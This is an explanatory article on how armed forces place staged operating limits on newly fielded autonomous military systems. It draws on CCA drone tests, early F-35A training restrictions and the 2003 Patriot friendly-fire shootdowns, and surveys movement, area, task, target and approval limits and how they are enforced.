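# Staged Operating Limits on Newly Fielded Autonomous Military Systems

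## What it means to field an autonomous system under limits

When an armed force receives a new autonomous vehicle, aircraft, vessel or weapon, it often lets the system do only part of what it was built to do. A drone may have to stay over a test range, fly with only one type of crewed aircraft, or carry only inert missiles. The force relaxes these restrictions step by step as test results and experience accumulate. This practice is old in aviation but fairly new for machines that make some of their own decisions. Most of the public documents about it are American, and much less information is available about what other armed forces do.

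The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), jet-powered drones that fly beside crewed fighters, are a current example. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A. In early 2026 the YFQ-44A flew with inert weapons attached so that engineers could check its handling. Further tests confirmed the data link between the aircraft and the weapon. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* that in July the aircraft fired an inert air-to-air missile at a virtual target over the Mojave Desert. The Air Force added that a human operator still makes the decision to release any weapon.

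Other tasks followed one by one. In October an F-22 pilot took airborne tactical control of a YFQ-44A (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). On 26 October several CCAs flew as a group for the first time and practised tactics against distant aircraft (UA.News, *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, citing Defense News). By 1 December the YFQ-42A had also fired a missile at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Two days later, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) described four of the drones on their way to Florida to join a large group of crewed aircraft for the first time. The Air Force had signed the first production contracts in June, a month before it announced the first missile shot.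 It does not appear to have published a list of the tasks it now permits, so outsiders have to infer them from the tests.

### The basic terms

An *autonomous system* is a machine that pursues a goal in the physical world without continuous human control. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses a similar definition. It covers military machines that act physically and independently, and excludes simple automatic devices, software that only advises people, and automated functions on a vehicle that a human operates. The category therefore includes a CCA that receives a general instruction and works out its own flying, but not a fighter's autopilot.

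An *autonomous weapon system* is a narrower category. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, gives the usual American definition, which is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It remains one even if an operator watches and can override it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a model of aircraft does not. A pilot who sends a drone against four aircraft on the radar screen is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the pilot instead tells it to attack any aircraft of that model it meets, it is an autonomous weapon. As the Air Force describes the CCA, it is an autonomous system but not an autonomous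 weapon system.

An *operating limit* is a rule or technical setting that restricts what a fielded system may do, where or when it may do it, or whose approval it needs. The *operating envelope* is the full set of tasks the force currently allows the system to perform and the conditions in which it may perform them. *Widening* means relaxing a limit to expand this envelope.

The Department of Defense directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, and expressly excludes testing, exercises and experiments. By that definition, the CCAs that flew to Florida in December 2026 were not yet fielded, although military crews had been working with them since the spring. Most of the interesting questions about limits arise in this in-between period. Here, *early fielding* means the time when military units have a system but testing and training are still incomplete, whatever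 the system's formal status.

### From development to full use

A new military system normally goes through several kinds of testing. The manufacturer tests it first. Government teams then do developmental testing to check whether the system meets its technical requirements and to find faults while engineers can still correct them fairly cheaply. Operational testing checks whether military crews can do their job with the system in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. The Department of Defense guidebook adds post-acceptance testing, which continues while the force operates and maintains the system. In the simplest version of this sequence, units receive the system after operational testing and move to full use once they have trained crews, spare parts and settled procedures.

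Forces often depart from that order deliberately. Crews can discover things that a test team following a list of requirements will miss, and someone has to work out tactics before the system is needed. The Air Force created an Experimental Operations Unit for the CCA in June 2025. Its commander, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, said in February 2026 that effort would shift from developmental testing to "experimental operations", in which airmen try out ideas instead of verifying requirements. He did not mention the usual initial operational test, and Gen. Dale White said this was deliberate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. White preferred the term "operator orientation".

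By April the unit was flying the YFQ-44A daily. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* reports that the unit checked the aircraft before and after flight, loaded and unloaded weapons, and instructed the aircraft while it taxied and flew. Edwards Air Force Base's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* explains that officials combined the authority of the testing and operating commands to involve operators this early. The Air Force's operational testers observed a later exercise in Nevada. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* quotes their commander as saying that they could gather data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process".

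The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has made a serious case against this overlap. In its 2012 annual review, it called the planned overlap between development and operational testing of the F-35 fighter "unacceptable". A year later, it found that testers had made little progress on the first version with a planned combat capability because they had spent so much effort finishing earlier versions, fixing known faults and rechecking new software. Early users may speed up learning, but they do not finish the tests, so if crews are to fly in the meantime, something has to keep them inside the conditions that testers have already checked.

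### Ordinary practice with crewed aircraft

A new crewed aircraft is limited to a flight envelope, and test pilots call the work of enlarging it *envelope expansion*. Engineers predict how the aircraft will behave at each combination of speed, height and load. A test pilot flies a point well inside the predicted envelope, and the engineers compare the recorded data with the prediction. If the two agree, the next flight goes a little faster or turns a little harder. If they disagree, testing stops until the engineers understand why. Other pilots stay within the part of the envelope that this process has cleared.

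The early F-35A is an unusually well-documented example, because the Air Force began training pilots on it when the aircraft was only about a third of the way through development. Gilmore (2013), in *F-35A Ready For Training Operational Utility Evaluation (OUE)*, assessed the first course, which four student pilots took at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in the autumn of 2012. Gilmore was then the Pentagon's director of operational testing. The main flying limits were these:

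| Subject | Limit on the 2012 training flights |
|---|---|
| Speed | 550 knots or Mach 0.9 above 8,000 feet; 500 knots below |
| Load on the airframe | Between −1 and +5 g |
| Angle of attack (between the wing and the oncoming air) | Between −5 and +18 degrees |
| Descent | Any descent faster than 6,000 feet per minute required four minutes of level flight between 8,000 and 20,000 feet |
| Handling | No rapid stick or rudder movements, aerobatics or stalls |
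| Light and weather | Daylight and clear air only; no operations within 25 nautical miles of lightning |
| Formation | No close formation; no formation take-offs or landings |
| Weapons | None, real or simulated |

Night and cloud were off limits because nobody had finished the tests to certify the aircraft for them, and lightning was off limits because the aircraft had no qualified protection against it. Gilmore's full list also includes missing functions, such as the lack of a targeting sensor. These are not operating limits in the proper sense, because an operating limit restricts something the machine could physically do.

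The Air Force relaxed its limits on F-35 flights in steps. It first issued a one-time release to ferry the aircraft to Eglin. In February 2012 it allowed local flights, but only by pilots already qualified as F-35 test pilots, and it used those flights partly to collect data on how often sorties ended early. In July it allowed training, on condition that a second aircraft accompanied each flight, that staff on the ground could reach the manufacturer's engineers, and that crews monitored every engine start with special equipment, because a faulty valve had once caused a fire. The Air Force had identified eight "serious" risks before these releases, and it did not revise any of them in July. The wider clearance was acceptable largely because the students were experienced, with an average of 1,588 flying hours, and each made only six flights.

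Gilmore wrote that such restrictions were typical of a test aircraft partway through its programme but "very atypical" of a fighter used for student training. His office had advised delaying the evaluation until the aircraft had some combat capability. Pilots had to keep checking their manoeuvres against an unusually tight envelope, and one student named this as his top safety concern because it drew his eyes away from other aircraft. The limits also hid how serious some faults were. The radar failed completely on two sorties, which did little harm in clear daylight but would have mattered a good deal in cloud or crowded airspace. A good record inside a narrow envelope is fairly weak evidence of how an aircraft will perform in a wider one. All four students passed, but Gilmore warned against using the result to decide whether inexperienced pilots could train on the aircraft.

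### What autonomy adds to the envelope

Nearly every flying limit in the F-35A table is a physical quantity or a condition that a pilot can recognise. "Stay out of cloud" is a workable rule because pilots can recognise cloud and know what to do if it appears ahead. Much of the safety of the 2012 flights depended on pilots' ability to recognise such conditions and respond to them.

An autonomous aircraft still has limits on speed, load and altitude. But its envelope must also cover the situations it has to interpret and the decisions it may make, such as whether it may choose its own route, how close it may come to another aircraft, what it does when the radio link fails, and which objects it may treat as targets. Even a simple weather limit works differently, because either a person must keep the aircraft away from the weather or the aircraft must detect the weather itself. The Department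 of Defense guidebook describes this change as a transfer of responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

Air Force officers described the matter in these terms well before the CCA flew. The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say* reports that in 2022 Maj. Gen. Scott Jobe listed the behaviours he considered well established: automatic take-off and landing, routing, fuel planning, and holding a position in formation. These are tasks and decisions, which an airspeed figure would not describe.

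They are also harder to expand by small steps. When a test pilot has flown an aircraft at two speeds, engineers usually have good physical reasons to expect similar behaviour at the speeds in between. Situations cannot be ordered on a scale in the same way, so a boat's software may recognise fishing vessels in calm water and in rain, and still fail when the sun is low behind them. The guidebook warns that opaque software and AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. Some designers respond with runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler trusted function near a safety boundary, but a monitor can only guard boundaries that someone has specified.

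Software also complicates the limits, because an envelope applies to a particular combination of machine and program. By February 2026 the YFQ-44A had flown with autonomy software from two suppliers, and Jensen said of the various programs and airframes that "they're not equal", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Shield AI, one of the suppliers, hopes eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News. The airframe would be the same and every physical limit could stay in place, but the engineers' changes would determine whether the previous day's evidence about the aircraft's decisions still applied.

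### Temporary limits, permanent limits and rules of engagement

An armed autonomous patrol boat may hold its fire when it encounters a ship for different reasons. The navy may not have finished testing the boat's ability to identify ships at night. That is a temporary operating limit, which better evidence could remove. The other ship may be a hospital ship, which the law of war protects. Testing cannot remove that prohibition, though a better sensor can help the boat comply with it. Or the commander may have ordered all vessels on the patrol, including crewed ones, not to fire unless attacked. That order is a rule of engagement. It reflects the aims and politics of one operation, and the commander may change it without new evidence about the boat.

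The Department of Defense directive requires people who use such weapons to comply with the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. It separately requires commanders to use each system in a manner consistent with its testing, certification and approval. Commanders therefore may not use a boat in untested ways just because a rule of engagement has been loosened, and an unlawful attack remains unlawful even if the boat's trials were successful.

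People most easily confuse permanent and staged limits when they discuss human control over weapons. The Air Force requires a person to decide on every CCA weapon release. American policy does not make this rule permanent, though it looks like a lasting ethical limit and many people would like it to be one. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it allows autonomous weapon systems, most of them only after senior officials have approved them. The Air Force could therefore keep its rule indefinitely as a matter of principle, or treat it as the current stage of a longer programme and seek approval to relax it. In 2022, The War Zone summarised the official expectation as human control of such decisions "for the foreseeable future", which is consistent with either course.

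## Why new systems start with narrow limits

An armed force has four main reasons to begin with narrow operating limits on a new autonomous system. Nobody knows how the system will behave in situations that testers have not tried. Its operators have not yet learned how it fails. Every copy runs the same software, so one fault can appear across the whole fleet. Commanders can answer for using a weapon only if they can roughly foresee what it will do. These reasons support different limits, and some apply just as much to a system that has been in service for twenty years. The Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, is a useful case for testing them.

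### Untested situations

Engineers normally write down what a machine must do, and testers check that it does it. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems explains why this works badly when the requirement concerns behaviour. Its example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without touching anything else nearby, an instruction a human worker would understand at once. If engineers require that the arm never touch objects, they contradict the requirement that it grasp the tool. If they list the objects to avoid, the list will omit anything left on the bench later. If they ask only for sensible avoidance, testers have nothing definite to test.

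Machine-learning components make a system harder to test because they derive their rules from training data, and often nobody can read those rules afterwards. The guidebook describes a vehicle that appears to recognise stop signs but stops whenever its camera detects a certain shade of red. It would pass every test in which the only red object was a stop sign. Weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy action can also combine in billions or trillions of ways, so testers can test only a sample of these combinations.

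This is a strong reason to keep a new system close to the conditions in which people have tested it, and to use fairly crude limits. Nobody would write a rule about red objects without knowing that red was the problem, but a rule that confines the vehicle to one base prevents many such surprises without anyone having to predict them.

### Unfamiliar failures

Operators of ordinary military equipment spend years learning to avoid its dangers. With an autonomous system, designers and testers must supply much of that caution in advance, a transfer the guidebook calls "a massive, complicated endeavor". For example, a truck driver slows down on seeing children near the road, but if the truck drives itself, someone must have foreseen that situation, decided what the truck should do, and checked that the truck does it.

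People still supervise most of these systems, but according to the guidebook, they have no veteran operators of military autonomy to learn from and no past battles to study. Hall (2017), then an autonomy analyst on the US Joint Staff, wrote in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that operators found it increasingly hard to predict how a system would perform against an enemy who adapts.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, advises first-time users of automated systems to expect a debugging period in which they learn what the system can do. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems. He adds that users often have to work out for themselves how to use a system, because its developers fail to anticipate the problems it will create. Narrow limits let crews make these discoveries where a failure does less harm.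 But crews will discover only the failures that happen inside the limits.

### Repeated faults

Two copies of the same program tend to make the same mistake when given the same input, whereas if a tired gunner misreads a radar screen, the gunner in the next vehicle may well read it correctly. Adding vehicles that run the same program therefore gives less protection against mistakes than adding people would.

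In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which struck an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces the failure to a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Any battery that ran the same software for as long would have had the same problem, and a firm rule requiring regular restarts would probably have contained it.

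Yet this danger does not fade as a system ages. Each software update can bring it back, and the Patriot was about seven years old in 1991. The danger is also a better reason to field a few copies first, or to update them in batches, than to restrict what each copy may do.

### Answering for the effects

Before sending out an autonomous weapon, a commander has to judge whether its likely effects are lawful and worth the risk, which requires a fair idea of what it will and won't attack. Limiting the weapon's area or targets helps because it reduces the number of outcomes the commander has to consider. Hall noted that American forces have for decades had defensive weapons that can fire automatically. He thought their record showed a need for safeguards against civilian casualties, premature fire, attacks on friendly forces and accidental escalation.

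A narrow limit helps only if the commander understands how it works. In one of the 2003 shootdowns, an officer apparently gave an order without realising that the system would treat it as permission to fire.

### The Patriot before 2003

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station for the crew, and missile launchers. Its computer classifies what the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

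The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984 and, according to Hawley, told crews not to use automatic mode. There was a good technical reason for this operating limit. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system built to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot worked much lower, in cluttered airspace where objects were far easier to confuse with one another. Hawley's early studies for the Army supported the restriction.

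The limit ended during the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched Patriot to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds they hit. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no battery shot one down. The Army came out of the war confident in the automatic mode, although success against Scuds was little evidence that Patriot could tell a friendly aircraft from a missile. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper urging caution and made the same case to the people who developed the system and its training, but he writes that he "got nowhere".

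### The three incidents

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's record in Iraq. Up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four allied countries took part. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

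The first shootdown happened in the early hours of 23 March, local time. A Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The battery crew fired after having about one minute to decide.

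Several things had gone wrong. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked a full picture of the airspace. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also judged that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

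Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy air defence site and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. The battery's crew had little chance to decide anything and thought Iraqi mortars were attacking them, according to an embedded reporter's account in the AI Incident Database. According to *Machine Failing*, pilots already disliked flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

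On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White. In the military's account, as summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming missile, and the command centre entered it as one. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the others seem more reliable, although the batteries were using the same kind of equipment and making the same mistake. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could generate false missile tracks. If that happened here, the second report was hardly independent confirmation.

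Hawley's account of the final order is more troubling. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, and the system fired automatically. No ballistic missile existed, so the interceptor's seeker searched for a target and found the F/A-18. According to the military's summary, however, the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The accounts may describe the same order, but they disagree about whether anyone meant to fire.

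### What the Defense Science Board concluded

The Defense Science Board still called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Batteries had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they protected. The panel was confident of eight interceptions and thought the ninth probable. It found three shortcomings behind the friendly-fire incidents:

- The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed this, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.
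- Patriot and other air defence systems did not share a reliable picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The battery's procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack. They were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust them.

During the war, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile. At that ratio, even a very small error rate matters. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. Many of those flights may never have come near a battery, so the true error rate was probably higher. By Hawley's count, Patriots fired in only 11 engagements, and in two of them, nearly one in five, they shot down friendly aircraft. The same automatic mode would have looked much better in a heavy missile attack, with dozens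 of missiles and few friendly aircraft nearby.

The panel recommended repairing the IFF, setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, improving communication between systems and giving operators more control over a battery's actions.

### How the crews had been trained

In 2004 the Army asked Hawley's laboratory to study what had happened. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane had described the problem to them as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army had made that minute harder after 1991 by using less experienced crews and training them less, even though the machine they supervised had become more complicated.

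Hawley found that the training consisted largely of rote drills. Crews qualified for duty if they could carry out the correct steps in the correct order, whether or not they could recognise a misleading track. The Army also taught them to trust the system without question. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even with someone at the controls. Later research on trust explains more of how this happens, but the basic fault was that the Army had made crews responsible for catching errors without teaching them what errors looked like.

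Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had predicted trouble and the incidents vindicated him. But the British inquiry supports his main point. It found that the crew that shot down the Tornado were "fully trained", but that their training had focused on generic threats and had not taught them to recognise false alarms. FlightGlobal described the operators as newly trained, which is consistent with the inquiry's finding, and their inexperience probably made the problem worse.

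### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, stopped batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controlling authority after take-off, and that engineers change the Tornado's cockpit warning to indicate every kind of IFF failure.

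The Army modified Patriot's software and displays and added oversight of firing decisions. It included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was perhaps the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong. But the Army did not lengthen training much, and its personnel system still reassigned operators before they became really proficient. During later tests of Patriot software, crews made similar mistakes, particularly when events did not follow the script.

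Nobody seems to have settled who should be held responsible for shooting down the F/A-18. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who gave the "ready" order, because he had not stopped the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair. In December 2004 a military spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Nobody disciplined the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado either. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules. Those procedures had allowed soldiers to kill two allied airmen without negligence, which suggests commanders had not foreseen what they were authorising.

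### What the case proves

The Patriot case strongly supports the argument about unfamiliar failures, but it is weaker evidence about untested situations because the Army already knew some of the dangers. *Machine Failing* reports that operational testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army neither fixed the problem nor covered it in operator training. The F/A-18's false track is a better example of a surprise.

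Tighter limits might well have saved the Tornado. The Army could have forbidden a battery without proper communications to fire on its own, or narrowed the computer's criteria to Iraqi weapons. Either rule would have carried some risk, since the crew would have had only about a minute to deal with a real anti-radiation missile. The F/A-18 case supports limits less clearly, because commanders had already imposed one. Standby kept the launchers from firing, but lifting it did much more than the officer apparently expected. A limit that depends on a person remembering the machine's mode can fail when it is needed.

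The Army had owned Patriot for 19 years, although it had upgraded the system several times. Its crews still lacked experience using automatic mode in airspace full of friendly aircraft. A force should therefore consider how long crews have used a particular mode in particular conditions, not only how long the system has been in service, and start with narrow limits again when the mode or the conditions change.

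Recent incidents with crewed air defences also support narrow early limits, though they are weaker evidence about automation. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, from a class the Navy had operated for decades, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Investigators cited the ship's lack of opportunities to train with the rest of its carrier group, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

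### What limits cost

Restrictions can take away a capability that a force needs. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot batteries to get permission before firing, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky Iraq had no more missiles for it to stop.

Limits also reduce what a force can learn. If a boat never leaves port in fog, the force gets no evidence of how it performs in fog. Hawley argues that expertise comes from practising difficult cases, so crews who are kept from those cases may never master the whole system. Crews may also miss useful new ways to use it. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. A strict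 rule about intended uses could have prevented them from developing this technique.

These objections are strongest when the restricted task is urgent and people cannot do it themselves. Operators who insist on approving every shot may be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack, and Hawley supports a high degree of automation there despite his criticism of Patriot. The guidebook describes a harder case but does not resolve it. A commander wants a system for an imminent operation because it could save lives, but testers have not covered some of the expected conditions and the system has already behaved in unintended ways. The commander might reasonably use it only in tested conditions, if the operation allows, though the pressure of war can make even that difficult.

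The case for fewer limits is also good when mistakes do little harm. An unarmed survey boat on an empty range can run aground without hurting anyone, and its engineers may learn more from a week of failures than from a month of cautious trips. The argument that limits reduce what engineers can learn is much weaker for armed systems operating among friendly forces or civilians. Simulators can show crews some false tracks and failed IFF replies without endangering anyone, although Hawley warns that they reproduce extreme situations poorly. The Army already had warnings about Patriot from exercises, operational tests and its own researchers, and more freedom to fire would have added little to them.

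## The kinds of limit and how they are enforced

The restrictions that commanders placed on Patriot batteries after the 2003 shootdowns did not change how the computer classified aircraft. The same mistake could have happened again, but it would have been less likely to kill anyone. Many operating limits *contain* a fault in this way, keeping it from doing serious harm without fixing it.

An armed force can limit how a system moves, where and when it operates, what tasks it performs, what it may attack, how many copies one person supervises, and which actions need human approval. Each kind of limit reduces the damage from some failures but has almost no effect on others.

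### Movement

Limits on speed, height and separation give the machine, or the person watching it, more time and room to correct a mistake. A drone flying high can recover from a bad manoeuvre that would make it crash if it were flying low. Low speed also reduces the damage if the correction comes too late.

For a ground vehicle, engineers can calculate the speed limit. Suppose an autonomous truck reliably detects obstacles up to a distance *d*. It travels at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to react, and then brakes with a deceleration *a*. It covers *vt* before the brakes act and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, so its highest safe speed is the one at which

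*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Suppose the truck reacts in 0.5 seconds and decelerates at 4 m/s². If tests have proven detection out to 40 metres, it may drive at 16 m/s (58 km/h), because it needs 8 metres to react and 32 to brake. If tests prove detection out to 60 metres, it may drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The 50% increase in range allows only a 25% increase in speed because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

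If a unit allowed 20 m/s while the proven detection range was still 40 metres, the truck would be moving at about 45 km/h when it hit an obstacle first detected at that range. With the same brakes and reaction time, the limit can therefore rise only after engineers have proven that the truck detects obstacles further away. A long record of safe driving at 16 m/s would not be enough, because the truck may never have had to detect anything at 60 metres.

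The limit also depends on ground conditions and communication delay. If wet ground halves the truck's deceleration, a 40-metre range allows only about 11.7 m/s. Shay (2010), in *Pandora's Box*, a US Naval War College paper on armed ground robots, estimates that a satellite link between continents takes half a second to carry video to an operator and a command back. Adding that delay to the truck's reaction time would lower its dry-road limit from 16 to about 14.3 m/s.

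A speed limit based on this formula protects against late detection but not against a complete failure to detect an obstacle. If the software mistakes a ditch for a shadow, the truck will drive into it at whatever speed the limit allows.

### Place and time

Confining a system to one area keeps it close to conditions that testers have examined, and can keep it away from people it might hurt. For example, the American CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water and could release a torpedo at a submarine without human approval. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from a Washington think tank, rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines would have known where the minefields were.

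Time limits matter because the information behind an order goes out of date. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, flew to a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing there, it searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. The radius of that area grows in proportion to the delay, so a missile that arrives twice as late has four times as much sea to search and is more likely to find the wrong ship.

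A later weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), had the same problem. This small flying weapon could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. According to CNAS, its tests were successful, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because the risk of a mistaken attack grew with the search area and the length of the mission. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have raised costs and created new vulnerabilities.

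A geographic limit depends on accurate navigation. If an enemy jams satellite signals, a boat may leave its permitted area while its software calculates that it is still inside. The limit also does not protect anyone who enters the area. CAPTOR operated near very few bystanders, but a patrol boat near a coast will meet fishing crews wherever its boundary is drawn.

### Tasks and targets

A limit on tasks keeps faults in the functions that the force has ruled out from causing harm. AFCEA's *Robots Up in Arms* describes three US Army units that were preparing to go to war with robots armed, "for now", with nonlethal weapons. A mistaken shot from one of these robots would be less likely to kill, but the robots would still have to move among people, and a heavy machine can crush someone. A force can add tasks one at a time, an approach that the Department of Defense guidebook recommends and calls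 task-based certification.

Limits on target class rely on a stored library of approved targets' signatures. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with these signatures and does not attack without a match. CAPTOR used sound to detect submarines and did not attack surface ships. Such a limit guards against attacks on things that look or sound unlike the approved class, but does little to prevent attacks on things that resemble it, as when Patriot misidentified the Tornado as a missile.

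A target library also cannot settle every legal question. As Shay points out, soldiers are not allowed to attack an enemy who is wounded or has surrendered. A tank whose crew has just surrendered may look the same to a sensor as it did a minute earlier. Governments discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations have considered limits on targets, area and duration together. This makes sense because each limit leaves gaps that another may partly cover.

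### Supervision and approval

Limiting the number of systems per operator helps keep operators from being overloaded. A person watching twelve vehicles may be busy with one vehicle's alarm and miss another drifting towards a ditch. American forces had little choice about this limit with the ground robots they used in Iraq and Afghanistan. Shay reports that each robot needed its own operator, who had to stay within a few dozen yards of it in a city because concrete and steel weakened the radio signal.

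Giving an operator fewer machines is not always better, because an operator with one quiet machine and nothing to do may respond slowly when it needs help. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by a Royal Navy weapon engineer and Cranfield University researchers (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues), cites a psychological principle that links performance to alertness. It suggests adjusting a system's autonomy partly to keep its operator alert. A low ratio of machines to operators also does not fix a slow link or a badly trained operator.

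A rule that a person must approve an action stops a bad decision by the machine if that person has the time and information to recognise it. People also misjudge targets. CNAS cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which mistaken identification of targets led to about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces. Human operators made most of those mistakes. This is a good reason to improve the software, as CNAS argues, but it does not show that software would have done better in the same situations. It does show that a person's approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Approval also does not prevent movements that nobody requested, which became an important problem with the SWORDS robots in Iraq.

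### Software, orders and qualified crews

The army in the speed example could enforce its truck's limit in three ways. Engineers could program the truck never to exceed 16 m/s. A commander could order its supervisors to keep it below 11 m/s on wet roads. Or the army could allow only specially qualified crews to use it.

A software boundary works every time and does not depend on anyone's memory. Shay gives the example of a remotely driven robot that stops its motor when it comes within four inches of a wall. The operator can still reverse the robot but cannot drive it any closer. However, software can enforce only what the machine can measure, and an error in the boundary affects every machine that runs it. A rigid boundary can also be dangerous, for example when a truck has to escape gunfire.

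Orders are more flexible. A commander can issue one within minutes, and it can refer to things no sensor measures, such as a religious festival or a rumour of an ambush. But people have to remember the order, notice when it applies and understand what lifting it will do, as the Patriot standby order showed.

Restricting a system to qualified crews makes sense when its faults are hard to describe in a rule but an experienced person can recognise them. Spayne and colleagues explain that in the British armed forces, one set of authorities certifies that equipment is safe to operate and another trains people to operate it safely, much as a car must pass a roadworthiness test and its driver must hold a licence. They argue that an autonomous system falls between the two, because people who train sailors are not equipped to examine the data that trained a machine. They propose a third certificate,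 provisional at first, for a system that is "safe to operate itself safely". This was not yet British practice, and they were still testing the proposal through interviews.

Skilled crews can also make a system look better than it is, as the experienced students may have done for the early F-35A. If expert supervisors quietly corrected an autonomous boat's mistakes, the navy would learn little about how novices would cope with it.

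Forces normally use all three methods and need to check for gaps between them. If the truck's crew forget the wet-road order, the software will still allow 16 m/s. At that speed on a wet road, the truck would need 72 metres to stop, but it can detect obstacles only up to 40 metres away.

### Runtime assurance

A fixed speed cap is a crude software boundary because it applies whether the road is empty or blocked. Runtime assurance can respond to changing conditions. The Department of Defense guidebook describes it as a predictable "wrapper" around the autonomous software that can intervene and bring the system to a safe condition.

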